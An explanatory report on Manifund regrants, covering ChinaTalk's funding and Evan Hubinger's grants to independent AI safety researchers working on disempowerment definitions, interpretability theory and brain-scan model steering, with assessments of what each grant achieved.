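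Joel Becker, who led the grant, was already a regular listener but wondered why the best English-language coverage he could find had so little money. He worried that other funders knew something he didn't. Schneider was reluctant to answer many of his questions in public, so they talked privately. Afterwards, Becker thought the opportunity looked too good to be true and consulted two people he trusted, one of them a China specialist who had once been mildly sceptical of Schneider's technical knowledge. Both were enthusiastic.

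Becker concluded that others hadn't funded ChinaTalk for reasons that didn't count against the project. Philanthropists were nervous about China because of the politics and their own lack of expertise, and advertisers had similar fears. Funders in the effective altruism movement also avoided anything that might encourage an AI race between the United States and China. Becker thought this was a mistake in ChinaTalk's case, because Schneider was promoting better information, not a race. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, was very enthusiastic about ChinaTalk but too busy to consider such a small grant. Schneider had left this endorsement out of his proposal, which Becker took as evidence that Schneider was bad at writing for funders and wasn't trying to manipulate them.

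Becker first offered $10,000 and later added $5,000, although by then he had become "more bearish". Schneider's Manifund account shows both sums, a few gifts of $1,000 or less, and a payment of $20,000 in about August 2024, for a total of $37,567. Manifund names only Becker and Hubinger as the regrantors, so the $20,000 probably came from Hubinger. The 2024 date fits, because Manifund described all nine of Hubinger's 2023 grants as technical AI safety, and ChinaTalk doesn't do technical AI safety work. But the account doesn't list the donor, and Hubinger's reasons are not public.

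By 2025, ChinaTalk had 51,000 subscribers and a team of six. Richardson was particularly impressed that it had covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before January 2025, when DeepSeek's success surprised much of the West. Its work included an English translation of an interview with DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. ChinaTalk has since received money from Coefficient Giving and others, and as of 2026 it describes itself as a "hybrid think tank and media outlet".

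The grants explain only a modest part of this growth. ChinaTalk's audience had grown by 140% in the year before the first grant, and then took more than a year to grow by another 96%. The grants also totalled only a quarter of what Schneider had requested, which was not enough to pay for the fellow. Schneider had won a grant in 2019 from Emergent Ventures, a programme for people with ambitious ideas, to explain the rise of Chinese technology, although Manifund says its money was the first outside funding ChinaTalk received. The most likely benefit, which Manifund mentions, is that Schneider could spend less time on consulting, a substantial change for an organisation with a budget of $35,000.

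The ChinaTalk case therefore supports Manifund's preference for small organisations, but the regrantors did not follow that preference very far. Becker had wanted ChinaTalk to receive at least $50,000 from Manifund. It received about $38,000, over half of it roughly a year after he made his case. Apollo, which had already been promised more than $2 million, received eight times as much as ChinaTalk in its first round alone.

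## Grants to independent researchers

In 2023 Hubinger also gave a total of $100,000 to three projects by individual researchers, the same amount he gave Apollo. Damiano Fornasiere and Pietro Greiner, two mathematics students, received $60,000 to write a paper on agency. Lawrence Chan, who had just left a job evaluating AI models, received $25,000. Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple, who wanted to link brain scans to language models, received $15,000.

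When Hubinger funded the two students, he wrote that he generally looks for a mentor with a solid research record who will oversee the work. He thought completely independent research was "rarely a good idea for junior researchers", but that their research tended to go quite well when someone more senior guided it.

### Defining disempowerment

Fornasiere and Greiner's project met this condition. Hubinger suggested that they apply, according to the project's Manifund page, *Agency and (Dis)Empowerment*. Fornasiere had drafted preliminary results as part of his selection for the research phase of MATS. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, passed the draft to Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who agreed to supervise a full paper. Greiner, who had helped with the draft, joined the project.

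They asked for $30,000 to support two people for six months, $20,000 for tax, and $10,000 for three or four trips to London to see their supervisors. The support and tax came to about $4,200 a month each, less than half of Chan's rate.

They wanted to define mathematically what it means for one agent to take power away from another. They worked with causal models, which set out which variables influence which others, and had two draft definitions.

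Under one definition, B's policy disempowers A if a different policy by B would let A make a different decision and end up better off. Suppose an employer insists on fixed hours, and an employee's best response is to pay for childcare. She would prefer to collect her children herself, which flexible hours would allow, so the employer's policy reduces her power over her own decisions.

The other definition covers people who control an outcome but are limited in what else they can do because they have to control it. A tenant whose landlord won't repair the boiler may be able to keep the flat warm by staying in and relighting it every evening. If the flat were certain to be warm anyway, the tenant could go out and be at least as well off.

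Read literally, the employer's definition is so broad that a shop disempowers all its customers if it could have charged less, since at a lower price they could buy more and be better off. A usable version would probably need a baseline for what A can reasonably expect from B. The students planned to refine the definitions and find criteria that would detect every case of disempowerment in a causal model without false alarms. They hoped developers could then train AI systems not to reduce people's agency, but acknowledged that someone could also use a precise definition to train a system to reduce it.

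Hubinger was unsure how useful a mathematical definition of agency would be, or what anyone would do with it, though he thought it might help in building tests of how agentic an AI model is. He saw little risk of harm and paid the full amount requested. He seems to have funded the project more because of the senior researchers than because of the topic.

In a later update, the students reported three stays in London with their supervisors, a literature review that extended into community psychology, and several formal definitions related to harm, control and goal-directedness. They were preparing a paper to submit to a major machine learning conference, but it doesn't seem to have come out. Fornasiere's publication list had nothing on disempowerment as of May 2026, and ML Anthology, a database of machine learning papers, lists only one paper by Greiner, on another subject.

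Fornasiere and Greiner both stayed in the field. In *Relocating to Montreal to work full time on AI safety*, they asked for $10,000 to join Yoshua Bengio's safety team at Mila, a Canadian AI institute. Adam Gleave gave them the money, despite doubts about the theoretical research they would do there.

They wrote *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025), the paper in Greiner's listing, with Bengio and others. Its abstract, on Mila's website, describes a way to put an upper limit on the probability that an AI system's action will break a safety rule. Nobody knows which theory of the world is correct, so the method searches for cautious theories that are still plausible given the data. A guardrail could then block actions that look too dangerous under those theories. The paper leaves open how to turn the result into a practical guardrail.

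Fornasiere is now a senior research scientist at LawZero, a safety institute Bengio founded, and a mentor at MATS. The students had planned to treat agency as a matter of degree, and a 2026 position paper by Fornasiere and colleagues takes a similar approach. According to the summary on LawZero's *Research* page, the paper divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which can vary. But the paper is a non-technical overview, and the summary does not mention the earlier project.

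The grant therefore worked better as training than as payment for a paper. It is unclear how much of the training to credit to the grant, because Fornasiere already had a doctoral salary and had met his supervisors through MATS. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) also listed him as a member of their causality working group in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* on 31 July 2023, and the students mention joining that group in their update. Greiner had no other funding, so the money probably made more difference to him.

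### Lawrence Chan's change of subject

Chan was the exception to Hubinger's rule. In late 2023 he asked on Manifund for about $30,000 to spend three months exploring neglected research directions alone. He had left METR, which evaluates AI models, because his experience as a grantmaker had convinced him that safety researchers were crowding into a few areas, chiefly interpretability, jailbreaks and evaluations. He hoped to repeat the success of Neel Nanda's research on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. Nanda had started with toy experiments and worked with Chan to turn the results into papers that drew other researchers to the subject.

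Chan began with adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it fail. He thought researchers had largely dropped the subject after taking great interest in it two years earlier. One of his ideas was to test a variant that disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its inputs, to see when this works. Another was to check whether interpretability tools could separate the robust patterns an image classifier relies on from the fragile ones that attackers exploit.

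He also said he would consider the effort a failure unless he produced at least two literature reviews, a blog post and a toy problem with preliminary results.

Hubinger said he was normally "somewhat skeptical of totally independent alignment work", but Chan had a solid record, the ideas sounded exciting, and someone he trusted had recommended the grant. His main worry was that the grant would do little more than keep Chan learning and working, which he still considered worthwhile. Chan had raised the same concern about independent researchers. He had arranged for MATS staff to hold him to his plans and intended to find collaborators.

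Chan's Manifund account shows three payments, of $25,000, $200 and $4,800, but doesn't name the donors. The $4,800 matches a grant in Abramovitch's own account. The $25,000 almost certainly came from Hubinger, since he had wanted to pay the full $30,000 but was running short of money.

Hubinger's endorsement helped to fill the funding gap. Abramovitch had liked the proposal from the start, and said he completed the funding after looking into it further and seeing that Nanda and Hubinger both supported it. Nanda's recommendation may have mattered more, because Abramovitch had followed one before and been delighted with the result. Joel Becker declined to look into the project because he expected other regrantors to fund it, but he told Chan to come back if nobody had made an offer within two to four weeks.

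Chan soon dropped adversarial training. He had been right that it deserved more attention, but other researchers had published on the variant he wanted to test, and Anthropic and other laboratories were investing heavily in the area. He turned to the theory of interpretability, which he considered neglected compared with experiments, and completed two papers with collaborators.

One paper is about how to tell whether researchers understand a network. If they train a small transformer to pick the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63, they can prove how accurate it is by running all 16.8 million possible inputs, but that takes no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof has to use such an understanding, for example by showing that the network always attends to the largest number and then copies it. The shorter the proof and the higher the accuracy it guarantees, the more the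 researchers must have understood. Chan reported that this approach worked on small transformers trained for this kind of task, and that the proofs guaranteed a meaningful level of accuracy. He does not expect formal proofs to work for the largest models, but the project made him more optimistic about less strict arguments of the same kind.

The other paper is about superposition, the overlap of features that Hoogland's team had studied in a toy model, which showed it only in a single layer. Many interpretability researchers assume that networks also compute with overlapping features. On this view, a network approximates a large circuit of true-or-false operations in which few values are true at once. Chan and his collaborators built a mathematical model of such a network. In their model, superposition lets a network of a given size compute a larger circuit than it otherwise could, and the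 overlap can continue through many layers.

The paper makes a common assumption precise enough to examine, but by the end Chan, its co-author, had become convinced that real networks don't work this way. Any interesting computation seemed to need features that suppress or compete with one another, which these circuits do not allow.

Chan may have failed his test if it is read literally, because he had compiled one annotated bibliography before the grant and his final report doesn't mention a second review. But two finished papers, one with a blog post, are worth more than the reviews he had promised, and $30,000 is a low price for them, even counting the free computing power from two other organisations. He had less success with his larger aim of opening up a neglected field, as he ended up working in interpretability, an area he had called crowded.

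He would probably have done some of this work without the grant. He had already spent three weeks on it, living on his own money, and planned to ask for payment afterwards if it went well. The regrantors mostly relieved him of the risk of going unpaid.

### Steering a model with brain scans

Thiergart and Dalrymple's project depended much more on the funding. Manifund's *Activation vector steering with BCI* (brain-computer interface) sets out their plan. Thiergart had co-authored early work on steering, a way to change a language model's behaviour without retraining it. For example, researchers can record the model's internal activations on the words "love" and "hate", subtract the second set from the first, and add the difference as the model writes, which makes the text more affectionate. Other researchers had found that a simple linear mapping could translate one model's internal representations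 into another's. Thiergart and Dalrymple wanted to find out whether such a mapping could also connect a model to a human brain.

They planned to scan about 25 volunteers for an hour each with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity, while the volunteers used a screen and keyboard. They would then look for a mapping from the scans to a model's activations. If they found one, developers could steer a model towards a particular person's state of mind to represent that person's opinions better. Developers could also train reward models to reproduce humanlike brain states when judging answers, which they hoped would make the judgements more reliable in unfamiliar situations. They conceded in the proposal that AI systems may not make value judgements the way humans do, in which case the work would be wasted. Adrian Regenfuss liked the idea but suspected that existing models were too inflexible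 for it, and would have preferred to train new ones on brain signals.

Abramovitch gave the first $15,000 after interviewing Thiergart. She explained the idea clearly, had management skills that he thought the field lacked, and had good reviews from another funding network. Dalrymple had a reputation for insight and had suggested the experiment before seeing the first steering results. Abramovitch said he did not know enough about alignment or neurotechnology to judge the project, which he called "far more of a bet on the people". He also worried about the cost and whether Thiergart would work on it full-time. Hubinger matched his $15,000 but did not explain why on the project page.

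The project raised $30,150 of its full $244,000 budget. That would have paid the roughly $23,000 for the scanner, equipment, volunteers and an assistant, but the rest would not have covered one month of a researcher's salary. Abramovitch had meant his grant to get the project started while others contributed or the team arranged a cheaper version with another organisation.

In early 2024 Abramovitch reported that the team had not started because it lacked the minimum funding it needed, and that Thiergart would decide by the end of March whether to raise more, switch to something cheaper or return the money. A copy of Thiergart's Manifund account from about April 2025 shows no withdrawal or refund, and Abramovitch's account shows no refund by late 2026. The public record contains no results from the project.

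Nobody tested the science, so the failure is little evidence against it. The mistake was to release part of the money for a project that could not begin without much more. Hubinger's $15,000 went unused while he was telling other funders that he couldn't cover the last $5,000 for Chan. Releasing the money only once the project reached its minimum funding would have avoided this.

### How Hubinger found the projects

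Hubinger found two of the three projects through his own contacts. Someone he trusted recommended Chan, and Hubinger then encouraged Chan to post a proposal on Manifund. He also prompted Fornasiere and Greiner to apply. Both grants fit Manifund's argument that an active researcher hears about people before a foundation does, and in both cases the recipients did the funded work. Abramovitch found the third project, on steering, which never started because it lacked money. With only three cases, this difference may be chance, and Hubinger's contacts would not necessarily have prevented the lack of money.

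Regrantors also borrowed each other's reasons. When Abramovitch gave $8,500 to another independent researcher, the main reservation he listed was that unmentored alignment work "doesn't have a fantastic track record", the same words Hubinger had used about Chan. A project backed by several regrantors can therefore have fewer independent judgements behind it than the number of backers suggests.

The results don't clearly support Hubinger's preference for mentors. The supervised students did not publish the paper they had planned, while Chan, with no formal supervisor, finished two papers. But Hubinger's rule applied to junior researchers, and Chan was experienced and soon had collaborators.

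Other regrantors had more striking successes with independent researchers. Manifund's 2026 list of its best grants includes Abramovitch's $25,000 grant to Joseph Bloom, who later released a widely used interpretability library and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. It also includes Becker's $7,200 grant for five weeks of Robert Long's research on AI consciousness. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and the group has since raised more than $2 million. None of Hubinger's three grants to individuals is on the list. Manifund chose the listed grants for their success, so they don't show how often such grants turn out well.

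Hubinger may have funded other individuals too, since Manifund's public accounts identify only six of his nine technical safety grants from 2023.
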